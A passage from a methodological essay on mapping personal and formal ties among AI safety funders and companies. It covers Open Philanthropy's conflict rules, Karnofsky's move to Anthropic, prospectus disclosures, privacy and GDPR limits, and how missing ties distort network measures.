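By August 2025, Open Philanthropy's internal rules were more detailed. It acknowledged in a public summary that many of its team members had close personal ties to communities that benefited from its grants. Each grant investigator had to keep a list of relationships that might overlap with their work and update it at least once a year. The list covered family, romantic partners, close friends, people who supported them financially, former employers, and professional mentors and mentees.

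The legal team then decided which conflicts were serious enough to need action. The remedy could be to tell the other people approving the grant, have an independent reviewer assess the grant, or take the investigator off it, depending partly on how close the relationship was and whether anyone else could do the review. This partly answers the critics, since recusal was now explicitly an option, though it wasn't automatic even for a spouse.

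These lists would be far better evidence about friendship and advising than any public record, but outsiders can't see them. They also wouldn't amount to a map of the field, because each list is roughly one investigator's ego network. If two grantees are married to each other and neither knows the investigator, the list won't include their marriage.

### Karnofsky's move to Anthropic

Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic in 2021 with her brother and others. While still at Open Philanthropy, he moved to a role with no authority over grants, partly to clarify his part in funding decisions. He wrote that he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, and that the conflict wasn't going away. He said that selling the shares would make little difference, because he couldn't claim to be impartial while married to the president of an AI company.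 He also argued that most of the policies he favoured would, if anything, make the shares less valuable.

No disclosure rule required him to publish this. People's own statements are often the best record of a personal tie, but they exist only if someone chooses to make them.

As a private company, Anthropic had no duty to tell the public when it hired Karnofsky in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman reported the hire the following month, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models. His direct manager was Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than his wife or brother-in-law, but Kaplan had co-founded the company with both of them.

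The job changed what an employment map of the same four people would show. In 2017, only Dario Amodei and Christiano shared an employer. By 2025, Christiano worked elsewhere, and Karnofsky and the two Amodeis all worked at Anthropic, so the map would lose its only tie and gain three.

Two of the three people were siblings, and in 2017 the third was living with one of them and engaged to the other. Only their formal ties were new, but someone who compared the two dates might report that Anthropic had brought three separate people together.

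### What Anthropic's prospectus added

Anthropic's stock market listing brought the company under the securities rules. It filed a draft prospectus on June 1, 2026, but the filing was confidential (Fortune, 2026). The public could first read Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, about 20 months after the press reported Karnofsky's job.

Anthropic's prospectus contains evidence of Daniela Amodei's marriage in its table of share ownership, where a mapmaker might not think to look. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, her total of about 241 million shares includes roughly 264,500 stock options and stock units that belong to her spouse. These make up only about 0.1% of her total, but at the offering price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), they would be worth up to $22 million, less the cost of exercising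 the options. An ownership table can reveal a marriage this way only if the spouse also holds stock in the company.

Item 404 also requires Anthropic to disclose Karnofsky's pay if it exceeded $120,000. He is the husband of one director and executive officer and the brother-in-law of another, and he took the job within the three years that a new prospectus must cover.

The rule may not cover the families of the other five co-founders. Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, reports that Dario and Daniela Amodei are the only co-founders Anthropic counts as executive officers, although the others have titles such as chief science officer and chief compute officer. Each of the other five also owns about 1.4% of the company, below the 5% at which the rule would cover their relatives.

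Anthropic's seven co-founders are the members of a company that controls 50.1% of the shareholder vote on most matters. A securities lawyer would have to determine whether this makes each of them a large shareholder under Item 404. If it doesn't, Anthropic could hire the spouse of its chief science officer, at any salary, without reporting it under that item.

A map that links people who work at the same company would show the same tie between Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, as between any other two founders of Anthropic.

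A map's notes should give the date of the prospectus filing it uses, because the number of shares, the price and other details can change between versions. The October version left the number of shares and the price blank. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from November 17, gave 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The next day the company settled on 980 million at $83.

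Now that Anthropic is listed, Item 404 requires it to report related-person transactions every year. These reports should make marriages and family hires at the top of the company easier to find, but they don't have to include unpaid advice, because it involves no transaction. The business news site CTech, citing The Information, reports that the spouse of Anthropic's chief executive has advised him since the company's founding without holding an official position, and that the other founders turned down proposals to make the role more formal. The account relies on unnamed people, so a mapmaker should treat the tie as reported, not established.

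## Collecting unrecorded ties, and when to leave them out

Public records rarely show friendship or unpaid advice, so a mapmaker who needs those ties has to infer or ask about them. Some methods use only what people have published, while others involve asking someone about a colleague's private life. It makes sense to start with the least intrusive method that could answer the question, especially as more intrusive methods aren't always more accurate.

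### Who thanks whom

Researchers often thank the people who commented on a draft of their paper or forum post. *What 5,000 Acknowledgements Tell Us About Informal Collaboration in Financial Economics* (Rose and Georg, 2021) collected these thanks from 5,784 papers that six finance journals published between 1997 and 2011. Of the 14,787 researchers involved, 56% appeared only in the thanks, so a co-authorship map of the same papers would leave them out.

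Rose and Georg built two networks for each three-year period, one from acknowledgements and one from co-authorship. The table compares the two for 2009–2011. The last row is calculated from their counts of people and ties.

| 1,961 finance papers, 2009–2011 | Thanks | Co-authorship |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,186 | 3,213 |
| Ties | 33,630 | 3,306 |
| Separate components | 56 | 948 |
| People in the largest component | 6,932 (96%) | 654 (20%) |
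| Density of the largest component | 0.0014 | 0.0049 |
| Density of the whole network | 0.0013 | 0.0006 |

Someone could use the same papers to describe finance research as one connected field or as 948 separate pieces. Which network looks denser also depends on which of the two density rows they use. Rose and Georg report density only for the largest component, which makes the co-authorship network look denser because its largest component is so small. Across everyone in each network, the thanks network is about twice as dense, or slightly less if pairs who thanked each other count as two ties.

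Adding acknowledgements to a co-authorship map of AI safety would probably also connect many of its separate parts, but this alone wouldn't show that the field is unusually close-knit. The average finance paper had two authors, who thanked eight people, so acknowledgements would connect almost any field in which they are customary. The mapmaker would need to compare AI safety with another field that has similar habits.

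Cleaning the data takes a lot of work. Rose and Georg merged 18,949 spellings of names by hand and removed each journal's recent managing editors. Nearly every paper thanks the editor, so leaving them in would have made editors look far more central than they were. The staff of a fellowship such as MATS could look central on an AI safety map for the same reason.

Acknowledgements are also an uneven record of who helped. Women were thanked in 19% fewer papers than men of similar experience and academic output. Authors may ask women for comments less often or be worse at crediting them, or women may offer fewer comments. If authors are failing to credit women, the map will understate how much advising women do.

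Some authors may also thank a famous person for a two-line email to impress editors or readers. Rose and Georg consider this the main threat to their method, although they found several patterns that are evidence against it. *Acknowledgments. Informal Collaboration and Symbolic Power in Recent Analytic Philosophy* (Petrovich, 2021) studied the thanks in 2,073 philosophy articles as a sign of both prestige and collaboration. A tie inferred from a footnote thanking a prominent researcher could reflect either prestige or collaboration.

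For questions about money, the biggest limitation is that grant decisions don't come with acknowledgements, so this method misses most informal advice to funders.

### Shared backgrounds

Biographies can also suggest unrecorded ties, since two people who attended the same university at the same time may know each other. Hwang and Kim (2009) used this idea in *It Pays to Have Friends* to study the boards of large American companies in the Fortune 100 from 1996 to 2005.

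A director with no financial or family tie to the company or its chief executive normally counts as independent. By that test, 87% of the boards had a majority of independent directors. Hwang and Kim then looked for social ties, using five things a director and a chief executive might share: university, military service, home region, academic subject and industry. When they stopped counting socially tied directors as independent, the share of boards with an independent majority fell to 62%.

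In 2000, for example, ten of the 13 directors of the healthcare company Cardinal Health were independent by the usual test. Only five were still independent once Hwang and Kim counted social ties. One of the directors they ruled out came from the chief executive's home town, had graduated from the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

The ties seem to affect chief executives' pay. It averaged $12.8 million a year, and was about $3.3 million lower when a majority of the board was independent in both senses. A board that was independent only in the usual sense made no significant difference.

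Tung (2011) points out in *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* that Hwang and Kim measured shared backgrounds, not direct social connections. The drop from 87% to 62% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of boards were full of the chief executive's friends. Hwang and Kim's university test is fairly strict, because the two people must also have been born within three years of each other. Their regional test is looser and can match two people who were born in the same part of the United States and never met. The study is good evidence that shared backgrounds go with weaker oversight on average, but it can't show that a particular director is a friend of a particular chief executive.

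Some of these proxies would be almost useless in AI safety, where most people work in the same industry and many studied the same subject. Suppose 60% of the roughly 1,100 staff in the 2025 count had studied computer science. Counting a shared subject as a tie would create about 217,000 ties among them. If each person can keep up regular contact with only about 30 others, at most 16,500 pairs of staff can be in regular contact, so at least 92% of the proxy ties would join people who aren't. A narrower proxy, such as having worked on the same small team in the same year, would produce far fewer false ties.

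### Asking people directly

A survey can ask about ties directly. Monge and Contractor, in *Communication Networks*, describe two formats. People can mark those they deal with on a list of everyone in the group, or they can name their contacts from memory. A list helps people remember, but it misses ties to anyone the mapmaker left off. Few people would go carefully through a list of 1,100 names, so the list format works best for a single organisation or committee.

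The General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, began using an open naming question in 1985. Respondents name the people with whom they discuss important matters, then say which of those people are especially close to one another and which are strangers, according to *A Research Agenda for Survey Network Data* (Burt, Marsden and Rossi, 1985). The resulting network includes at most five people besides the respondent, so someone with 20 confidants looks much like someone with five.

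"Important matters" is also too vague for finding conflicts of interest. Burt and colleagues proposed separate questions about relatives, advice, socialising, closeness and work. For a map of AI safety funding, "Whose advice did you ask before recommending a grant in the past year?" would be more useful and less intrusive than "Who are your friends?"

Monge and Contractor warn that asking people about their contacts over the past day misses those they talk to less often, while asking about a long period can hide recent changes. A year seems reasonable for grant advice, since many funders make decisions only a few times a year.

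If the survey asks both people in each pair, the mapmaker can compare their answers. Suppose everyone reports 70% of their real ties, and one person's forgetting has no effect on the other's. The mapmaker would find 91% of the real ties by accepting any tie that either person reports, but only 49% by requiring both to report it. The first rule is better for estimating how connected a group is, but it lets one mistaken or malicious answer create a tie, so a map that names people should use the second.

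Interviews are slower but can establish what a tie involves. An interviewer can ask whether an adviser read the grant proposal or just had lunch with the grantmaker, whereas a survey might record both as "advice". Interviewees also volunteer things nobody asked about, so the interviewer may end up having to protect notes on private matters irrelevant to the map, such as a colleague's divorce.

The most intrusive method is to ask people about ties between others. In a mild version of this, respondents to the General Social Survey report which of their confidants know one another. Asking a researcher which of her colleagues are dating is much more invasive, and many of the answers will be gossip. A mapmaker should check any second-hand report of a personal tie with the people concerned, and drop it if they won't confirm it.

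### How well people remember their contacts

Surveys and interviews depend on memory, which can be poor. Between 1976 and 1982, Bernard, Killworth and their colleagues published a series of studies in which they recorded how much the members of various groups communicated and asked them to recall it. In *Informant Accuracy In Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded that people's accounts of their communication bear "no resemblance to their behavior". They also couldn't predict which contacts a person would forget or wrongly claim. This is especially bad for a map that names people, because nobody can tell which of its ties are wrong.

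Later researchers found more of a pattern in how people misremember. Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987), in *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, used principles from the psychology of memory to predict the kinds of mistakes different people would make, and their data strongly supported the predictions. A common mistake is to fill a gap in memory with what usually happens. Someone recalling last Tuesday's reading group might include a regular who was ill that day and forget a visitor who came once.

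If people misremember in this way, a survey should be better at finding who regularly advises whom than who attended a particular meeting. Minutes are a better source than memory for details such as who was in the room when a committee approved a grant.

*Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals* reused data from the earlier studies to test whether comparing people's answers could predict how accurate each person was. A mapmaker can make a rough version of this comparison. If nine members of a team describe much the same pattern of contact and the tenth describes a very different one, it is worth checking with the tenth before using that person's answers.

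All of this research is about contact, which people easily forget. Hardly anyone forgets whom they are married to or live with. The larger problem with these ties is that people may not want to tell a stranger about them. A promise of confidentiality helps only if people believe it, and they may doubt it in a small field, where the person running the survey may know many of the people in it.

### Whose ties get found

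Even a careful search will find more ties for some people than for others. Suppose everyone in a field has five personal ties, and the mapmaker finds 80% of the ties of well-known people but only 10% of everyone else's. The map will show an average of four ties for well-known people and half a tie for everyone else, so well-known people will look eight times as connected even though both groups have the same number of ties.

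How openly people write about themselves also affects how connected they look on a map. A blogger who writes about her group house may reveal several ties in one post, while a company researcher with just as many housemates may never mention them. If rationalists write about their lives more than company staff do, the rationalists will look more closely knit whether or not they are.

Some people have reasons to say less about their ties. In the replies to burner2's post about Anthropic, one commenter sympathised with people who play down their connection to effective altruism when they suspect a journalist is writing a hostile article. But the commenter also wanted Anthropic's leaders to say what they had gained from the movement, arguing that people will stop supporting shared funding and recruitment if nobody admits to benefiting from them. Another commenter understood the caution but thought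 it had damaged the movement's reputation.

Critics add to the imbalance by searching hardest for the ties of people they already distrust. Anthropic's critics have found old pledges, early investments and a wedding website. An equally thorough search into another AI company's leaders might turn up as much, or very little. A map that relies on the critics' research can't show whether Anthropic is unusual.

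Press coverage can also change a map suddenly. In August 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on the influence of the Anthropic chief executive's spouse, who has no official job at the company. Klawans (2026), in The Week, quotes the newspaper as saying that there were "scant details" about her online and that there had been efforts to remove references to her. A map made in July would probably have shown few of her ties, and one made in September could have shown many more, even though only the coverage had changed.

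The best protection against this is to check the same sources for everyone and spend about the same time on each person. The mapmaker can also record when a full search finds nothing, so that readers can distinguish that result from an entry left empty because nobody looked.

### When a personal tie is a public matter

The Wall Street Journal's investigation also covered the adviser's life before Anthropic. StudioAlpha, a venture fund, questioned in its newsletter whether this went too far. It noted that people often judge women close to powerful men by their relationships and private histories, but don't treat men the same way. It still thought the underlying subject was legitimate, because investors have an interest in knowing who influences the head of such a valuable company.

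The venture fund's distinction is sensible for a mapmaker, even though the fund isn't an authority on press ethics. According to CTech, the newspaper reported that her influence extends to major decisions and company strategy. A map of who influences Anthropic could include that as a reported advising tie. It should leave out her earlier private life, even though the details are now public.

The case for disclosure is strongest when someone has to judge a person or organisation they are close to. Tung describes a 2003 court case over a two-member special committee at the software company Oracle. Both members were Stanford professors, and they had to decide what should happen to a lawsuit against Oracle's directors. One director was also a Stanford professor and had taught one of the committee members. Another had directed millions of dollars in donations to Stanford, and Oracle's chief executive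 had given millions and was considering giving more.

These ties made the judge doubt that the professors could be impartial, even though none was a marriage or a job at Oracle and the New York Stock Exchange's rules didn't specifically prohibit them. The judge refused the committee's request to dismiss the lawsuit. An AI safety researcher who evaluates a model made by her former supervisor's company is in a similar position to the professors. She may be completely fair, but readers of her evaluation should know about the connection.

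Other safeguards can reduce the need to publish personal ties. *External Networking* found that companies with many connections between the chief executive and the directors made merger bids that cost shareholders an average of $473 million, $354 million more than other companies' bids. The effects were concentrated in companies whose shareholders had weak rights, which suggests that other good governance can partly make up for a friendly board. A funder that takes conflicted staff off a grant and brings in an independent reviewer likewise has a better case for keeping the relationship private, as Open Philanthropy has preferred to do.

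Personal ties can also be useful. Tung notes that closeness to a chief executive might help a director give advice, even if it makes the director worse at supervising. A map should therefore present a personal tie as a reason to look at how someone made a decision, without implying that the decision was corrupt.

Mapping a personal tie can intrude on the privacy of someone who has no role in AI safety. If a grantmaker is married to a schoolteacher, for example, the schoolteacher shouldn't appear on the map. Many people would hate to see an old relationship on a map, so former partners have an even stronger claim to be left out, unless the relationship overlapped with a decision it could have affected.

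People without power also have the most to lose. If a first-year fellow is dating a manager who decides which fellows to hire, the conflict of interest is the manager's responsibility, but gossip may well harm the fellow more. The manager's employer needs to know about the relationship, but the public needs to know at most that the manager had a conflict and whether someone else made the hiring decision.

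Safety can be a reason to leave out ties that seem harmless. Listing who shares a house may help a stalker find where someone lives. Naming a same-sex couple could endanger a partner who has family in a country that punishes homosexuality. A mapmaker usually can't tell who is at risk, so it is safer to leave such ties out by default than to wait for someone to object.

### Consent and European law

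Network surveys raise a consent problem that ordinary surveys mostly avoid, because a person who agrees to take part may name ten others who have not agreed. Burt and colleagues proposed checking the answers by telephoning one of the people each respondent had named. This would improve accuracy, but the call could also reveal to that person that somebody had named them as a confidant.

One option is to keep only the ties between people who have both agreed to take part. This is fair to everyone, but it loses a lot of data. If 60% of a group agree, and they decide independently, only 36% of the ties will be between two participants. Another option is to replace non-participants' names with a general description, such as "works for a funder", before storing the answers. That is enough to count how many researchers get advice from funders. University researchers should ask their ethics board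 about this before they start, because research rules can protect the people named as well as the people who answer.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to some kinds of personal data, including data about a person's sex life, sexual orientation, or religious or philosophical beliefs. Nobody may use such data unless an exception applies. The most relevant exceptions cover explicit consent, information that people have clearly made public themselves, and research with legal safeguards. Each country also makes its own allowances for journalism and academic writing.

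A list of marriages can fall under these rules. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that put some people's declarations of private interests online. It held that publicly naming someone's spouse or partner can indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, and that such information therefore gets the extra protection.

The label "effective altruist" might count as data about a philosophical belief, although this is less clear. That is another reason to record a public pledge instead.

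The exception for information people have made public themselves would cover an engagement a couple announced, but not one a newspaper uncovered. A mapmaker who relies on the newspaper needs another legal basis, such as the allowances for journalism or research.

The GDPR still applies to a map without names if someone could work out who the people are. Anyone who knows the field could identify a funder's director who was engaged to the sister of a grantee's employee and lived with two of the funder's advisers. With some exceptions, the GDPR also requires anyone who collects personal data about people from someone else to tell them. It can apply to mapmakers outside Europe too, so anyone planning to collect sensitive ties should get legal advice first.

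### A procedure for mapmakers

1. **Write down the decision the map is about**, such as who approved a set of grants. If formal ties are enough to answer the question, don't collect personal ones.
2. **Choose the least intrusive method that can work**, and run the same search on everyone who had a role in the decision.
3. **Record the source and dates of each tie**, including when it ended. Store names separately from sensitive answers, and delete whatever the map doesn't need.
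4. **Decide how to publish each tie**, using the table below.
5. **Show people their own entries before publication.** They should be able to correct mistakes and raise safety concerns, although someone with power over a grant shouldn't be able to veto a relevant tie that is already public.

| Kind of tie | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Thanks in a paper, or an advisory role that an organisation has announced | Names, source and date |
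| A personal tie that the people or organisations concerned, or an established news organisation, have published, and that bears on a decision about money, oversight or employment | Names, the kind of tie, the source and the decision it bears on, if the law allows |
| A personal tie that someone declared to their organisation because of such a decision, but that nobody has made public | "Disclosed conflict", without its nature |
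| Ties from confidential surveys and interviews | Totals for groups only |
| Shared backgrounds | Totals for groups only, without calling them friendships |
| Rumours, home addresses, past relationships that didn't overlap with a decision, and the ties of people with no role in one | Nothing, and don't collect them |

The engagement between Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei in 2017 belongs in the second row. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran, disclosed the engagement on the page about its grant to OpenAI, where Amodei's brother worked.

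A "disclosed conflict" entry should say whether the person stepped aside, since that is what readers most need to know. The mapmaker should use the label only after the person or organisation has confirmed the declaration and agreed to the entry. If naming the pair would reveal the nature of the tie, the entry can describe the decision instead: "One of the three people who approved this grant declared a conflict and took no part in the final vote."

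Sometimes a mapmaker finds a relevant tie that nobody seems to have declared. The first step is to ask the people involved, because they may have declared it privately. If they didn't and the matter is serious, the organisation's board or an experienced reporter can investigate it properly and give them a chance to explain, which a line on a diagram can't do.

Totals can identify people too. If a report states that all ten pairs on a five-person committee are close friends, it reveals ten friendships. A reasonable precaution is to publish no totals for groups of fewer than ten people and to replace any count from one to four with "fewer than five". The mapmaker should also check whether readers could identify people by subtracting one total from another. If a report counts 12 couples across the whole field and 11 after leaving out one small charity, the charity's staff will know that at least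 one of them is in the remaining couple.

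## Testing whether a finding survives missing people and ties

A single unrecorded tie can noticeably change a small map. On the earlier map of a funder, F, and its three grantees, X, Y and Z, F had a betweenness centrality of 1.0. Three of the six pairs had a tie, so the density was 0.50.

If X and Y turn out to share a house, that tie raises the density to 0.67. It also connects X and Y directly, so F links only two of the three pairs of grantees and its betweenness falls to 0.67. The original map understated how connected the group was and overstated the funder's importance.

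| Unrecorded ties added | Density | F's betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1.0 |
| X–Y | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.67 |
| X–Y and X–Z | 5/6 = 0.83 | 0.17 |
| X–Y, X–Z and Y–Z | 6/6 = 1.0 | 0 |

The second tie lowers F's score more than the first because Y and Z can then reach each other through X as well as through F.

Missing ties can also make a hub look less important. Suppose F never gave Z a grant, but F's director advises Z informally and the map omits this tie. On the map, F would then connect only one of the three pairs, and its betweenness would be 0.33 instead of 1.0. If the right people are on the map, missing ties can only lower the map's density, but they can raise or lower a hub's betweenness.

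Nobody can find every missing tie, so a mapmaker needs to repeat the calculation under other reasonable choices to see whether the finding holds (a sensitivity analysis). Researchers have studied how much missing data distorts results by deleting parts of networks they treat as complete and measuring what changes.

### How much data a map can lose

Kossinets did this with a network of 16,726 physicists and 22,016 papers from 1995 to 1999. The table shows roughly how much could be missing at random before each measure was off by more than 10%.

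| Measure | Missing papers | Missing authors | Authors who don't answer a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of co-authors | 14% | 10% | 30% |
| Clustering | 25% | Over 50% | 35% |
| Size of the largest component | 15% | 8% | About 30% |

Missing people have less effect in the survey column because a tie is lost only if neither person answers. When 30% of people don't answer, about 9% of ties are lost.

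The table doesn't include density, but its change can be calculated directly. If 10% of people are missing at random, the number of ties and the number of possible pairs both fall by about 19%, so density stays about the same on average. Density changed so much in the earlier boundary examples because each rule left out a particular kind of person. If a map is missing 10% of the ties but none of the people, density is always 10% lower.

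Missing papers made clustering look too high, while survey non-response made it look too low. These errors can partly cancel out, so Kossinets warns that fixing only one of them may make the estimate worse. This could happen if a mapmaker followed up with people who hadn't answered a survey but didn't add the missing papers.

Surveys that limit how many contacts people can name can also distort measures of the network. The physicists had 5.7 co-authors on average. To estimate that average to within 10%, a survey would have to let each person name about nine co-authors if one person's report is enough to count a tie, or about 31 if both people must report it. A limit of five names, like the one in the General Social Survey, would be too low even to estimate the size of the largest component.

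In random networks of the same size, limiting each person to two or three times the average number of contacts caused little distortion. The real network was more sensitive because some physicists had far more co-authors than average and tended to work with one another, so a limit removed many of the ties at its core. AI safety probably has a similar core. Kossinets suggests asking a small sample how many contacts they have before setting a limit, and using no limit if the answers vary widely.

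These percentages are best used as a warning, because they come from one network and Kossinets calls the assumption that data go missing at random "a big simplification". A map of AI safety that misses a fifth of the people in the field probably can't give a reliable average degree.

### Which centrality scores hold up

Costenbader and Valente (2003) drew random samples from 59 real networks and compared 11 centrality measures in the samples with the same measures in the full networks. The two sets of scores usually correlated fairly well, but their values were sometimes quite different. It may therefore be safer to report that someone ranks near the top than to give an exact score.

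Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, added or removed people and ties in computer-generated random networks. Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, in much the same way for all the measures they tested. This result makes betweenness look less sensitive to errors than it is on real maps. In random networks, people who score high on one measure usually score high on the others too, so there is little scope for errors to affect the measures differently.

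Real networks show bigger differences between measures. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, tested 16 measures on 113 networks, removing or adding up to 30% of the ties and making 1,000 altered copies each time. Degree held up best when ties were missing. With 30% removed, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was still at least 0.78, so at least about 89% of pairs kept their order if no two people had equal scores. Betweenness and most of its variants did worst, because removing one tie can send many shortest paths through different people.

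Most of these networks had fewer than 100 nodes, and about 44% of them were networks of film characters. In 91% of the networks, well-connected nodes tended to be tied to poorly connected ones, the opposite of the pattern among the physicists. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to AI safety, but the poor result for betweenness agrees with other research.

Shvydun also found that adding ties completely at random changed the rankings more than adding them between popular people or people with contacts in common. Many unrecorded friendships probably join people who already have contacts in common, so they may change the rankings less than the same number of random ties.

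Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, also prove that betweenness is discontinuous when ties have different strengths, so a tiny change in one tie can cause a large jump in a score. Suppose two advisers each connect a funder to a lab, and the map treats people who talk more often as closer together. If one adviser's route is slightly shorter, that adviser gets all the credit for connecting the pair, and a single extra phone call could shift all of it to the other adviser.

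Segarra and Ribeiro class eigenvector centrality as stable, but Cavallaro, De Meo and colleagues found in *On the sensitivity of centrality metrics* (2024) that removing a few nodes can change it drastically in networks with certain features. Both may be right, because a proof of stability only limits how much scores can change, and that limit may be too loose to be useful. The ranking that put elite universities above Anthropic used eigenvector centrality, so that ranking needs its own test.

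### Why losing central people does more harm

In the earlier example of a supervisor who wrote one paper with each of four students, the density was 0.4. If a map leaves out one student, three of the four ties remain and the density rises to 0.5. If it leaves out the supervisor, no ties remain and the density is zero.

If each of the five people is equally likely to be missing, the average density is 4/5 × 0.5, or 0.4, which is the true density. But no single map with one person missing would show 0.4. Errors from random omissions can average out over many maps and still leave a mapmaker's only map badly wrong.

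Smith and Moody (2013), in *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, removed people at random from 12 real networks. With data missing, they found it hard to measure how far betweenness was concentrated in a few people. They could measure closeness, and the number of people who named someone as a contact, much more reliably. Larger and more centralised networks were generally more robust to missing data.

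*Network sampling coverage II* (Smith, Moody and Morgan, 2017) tested what happens when central people are more or less likely to be missing. The errors were worse when central people were missing. Bonacich centrality, a relative of eigenvector centrality, was especially sensitive to losing them, while closeness was not. The measure of homophily based on people's behaviour was less affected than the measure of well-connected people's tendency to have ties to one another.

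AI safety maps can easily omit central people, such as grantmakers who never write papers or company leaders who avoid the effective altruist label. Deleting people at random won't show how much these omissions affect a finding, so a mapmaker should also check whether the finding holds after deleting the best-connected people.

Martin (2020) found that centrality rankings are often more robust when the missing people tend to belong to the same community than when the same number are missing at random. A map that omits a research group in Beijing might still rank the people in Berkeley about right, but it couldn't be used to decide whether AI safety is one group or several.

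### When the data create a difference between groups

Suppose two groups have 25 people each, and in both groups 60 of the 300 possible pairs have a tie, so the true density is 0.20. People in the first group write openly about their lives, so the mapmaker finds 75% of their ties. People in the second group are more private, so the mapmaker finds only 25%. The map shows densities of 0.15 and 0.05, a threefold difference that comes entirely from the missing ties.

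A mapmaker who knows the detection rates can correct each recorded density by dividing it by its detection rate. But detection rates are usually rough estimates, and an error in the rate changes the corrected density much more when the rate is low.

| | Open group | Private group |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded ties | 45 | 15 |
| Recorded density | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Estimated detection rate | 75% | 25% |
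| Corrected density | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plausible range for the detection rate | 65–85% | 15–35% |
| Resulting range for density | 0.18–0.23 | 0.14–0.33 |

Both detection rates could be off by ten percentage points in either direction, but the private group's range is almost four times as wide as the other group's. A report should state that the map can't show which group is more closely knit.

The correction also assumes that every recorded tie is real. If the source wrongly reports some ties, the mapmaker should subtract the false-report rate from both the recorded density and the detection rate before dividing. Suppose the source reports a tie for 1% of the pairs in the private group that don't have one. The corrected density is then 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17, so even rare mistakes matter when the source records few of the real ties.

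Clustered ties are another problem. Six people sharing a house have 15 ties among them, and a source will often include all 15 or none. If 15 of the private group's 60 ties come from one house, and the mapmaker finds a quarter of the other 45, the corrected density is about 0.15 when the house's ties are missed and 0.35 when they are found.

Even a perfect correction gives only the number of missing ties, here another 45 in the private group. It doesn't identify who has them, so it can't correct betweenness or the size of the largest component.

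Whether any correction works depends on why the ties are missing. *Missing data in multiplex networks* (2014) describes the three standard categories:

- **Missing completely at random**, as when a computer error deletes some records. One detection rate can correct the whole map.
- **Missing at random**, which confusingly means that the gaps depend on something the mapmaker has recorded. Teenagers might be more willing than adults to reveal their relationships, for example. A separate detection rate for each group can correct for this.
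- **Missing not at random**, as when people hide a tie because it creates a conflict of interest. The recorded ties can't show how many hidden ones exist.

The last category is probably the most common in a study of conflicts of interest, where a mapmaker also most needs complete data.

When no detection rate is available, a mapmaker can still calculate how uneven detection would have to be to explain a result. In the earlier invented community, the density was 0.30 among staff of effective altruist organisations and 0.05 among academics. If the source found 90% of the staff's ties, it would have to find only 15% of the academics' ties for the true densities to be equal. A gap that large is hard to believe for co-authorship, because journals and conferences publish authors' names, but it is quite plausible for shared houses.

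### Estimating a detection rate from two sources

Researchers can estimate how many ties are missing by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a search of acknowledgements finds 60 advising ties, a survey finds 40, and 30 appear in both. The acknowledgements contain 30 of the survey's 40 ties, so they probably capture about 75% of all advising ties. The estimated total is 60/0.75, or 80. Together, the two sources contain 70 distinct ties, so about ten are missing from both.

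This fails badly if both sources favour the same people. Suppose well-known people have 100 ties, of which each source finds 80%, and everyone else has 400, of which each source finds only 10%.

| | Well-known people | Everyone else | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ties | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Found by each source | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Found by both | 64 | 4 | 68 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 400 | 212 |

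The combined estimate misses more than half of the ties. Each source appears to detect 57% of ties but actually detects 24%. Calculating the two groups separately gives the right answer, which fits a warning in *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* (Hsieh, Ko and colleagues, 2018) that the error depends on which groups are more likely to be missing.

The separate estimate for everyone else would be unreliable because it depends on only four shared ties. With three shared ties, the estimate would be 533, and with five it would be 320. A mapmaker who finds so little overlap should report a wide range or collect more data.

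### Estimating which ties are real

A more ambitious approach is to estimate the probability that each tie exists. *Network structure from rich but noisy data* (Newman, 2017) starts with a model of how the true network produces the observed data, including the mistakes. It then estimates how reliable the data are and uses that to estimate the network.

In an invented example, 10% of pairs have a real tie. Two independent sources each report 60% of real ties and wrongly report a tie for 1% of the other pairs.

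| Sources that report a tie | Probability that the tie is real |
|---|---|
| Both | Over 99% |
| One | 73% |
| Neither | 2% |

Keeping only the ties that both sources report would discard many that are probably real. Adding up the probability of a tie for every pair gives a better estimate of density.

The example assumes that the mapmaker knows the error rates. Otherwise, two sources aren't enough, because different combinations of rates can fit the same data equally well. The mapmaker would need at least three independent sources, or outside information about one of the rates. The simpler method in the previous example needs only two sources because it assumes that neither reports false ties.

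*Estimating network structure from unreliable measurements* (Newman, 2018) extends the approach to data such as repeated measurements and the strength of ties. *Bayesian inference of network structure from unreliable data* (Young, Cantwell and Newman, 2020) provides a version for cases where the size and type of error are unknown, along with free code.

None of these methods can recover a kind of tie that leaves no trace in any source. Even ten co-authorship databases contain very little evidence about who shares a house. The probabilities are meant for calculating totals, so a 73% chance that two people are close friends does not justify naming them on a map.

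Simpler ways of filling gaps can make estimates worse. The tutorial *Missing Network Data* takes a real friendship network of 72 women in a sorority and treats 14 of them as if they hadn't answered the survey. It then compares several ways of estimating average closeness, which here runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people are fewer steps apart.

| How the tutorial treats the 14 women | Average closeness |
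|---|---|
| True value | 0.150 |
| Leaves them out | 0.110 |
| Assumes they named nobody | 0.089 |
| Assumes they named everyone who named them | 0.157 |
| Assumes they named 42% of those who named them | 0.135 |

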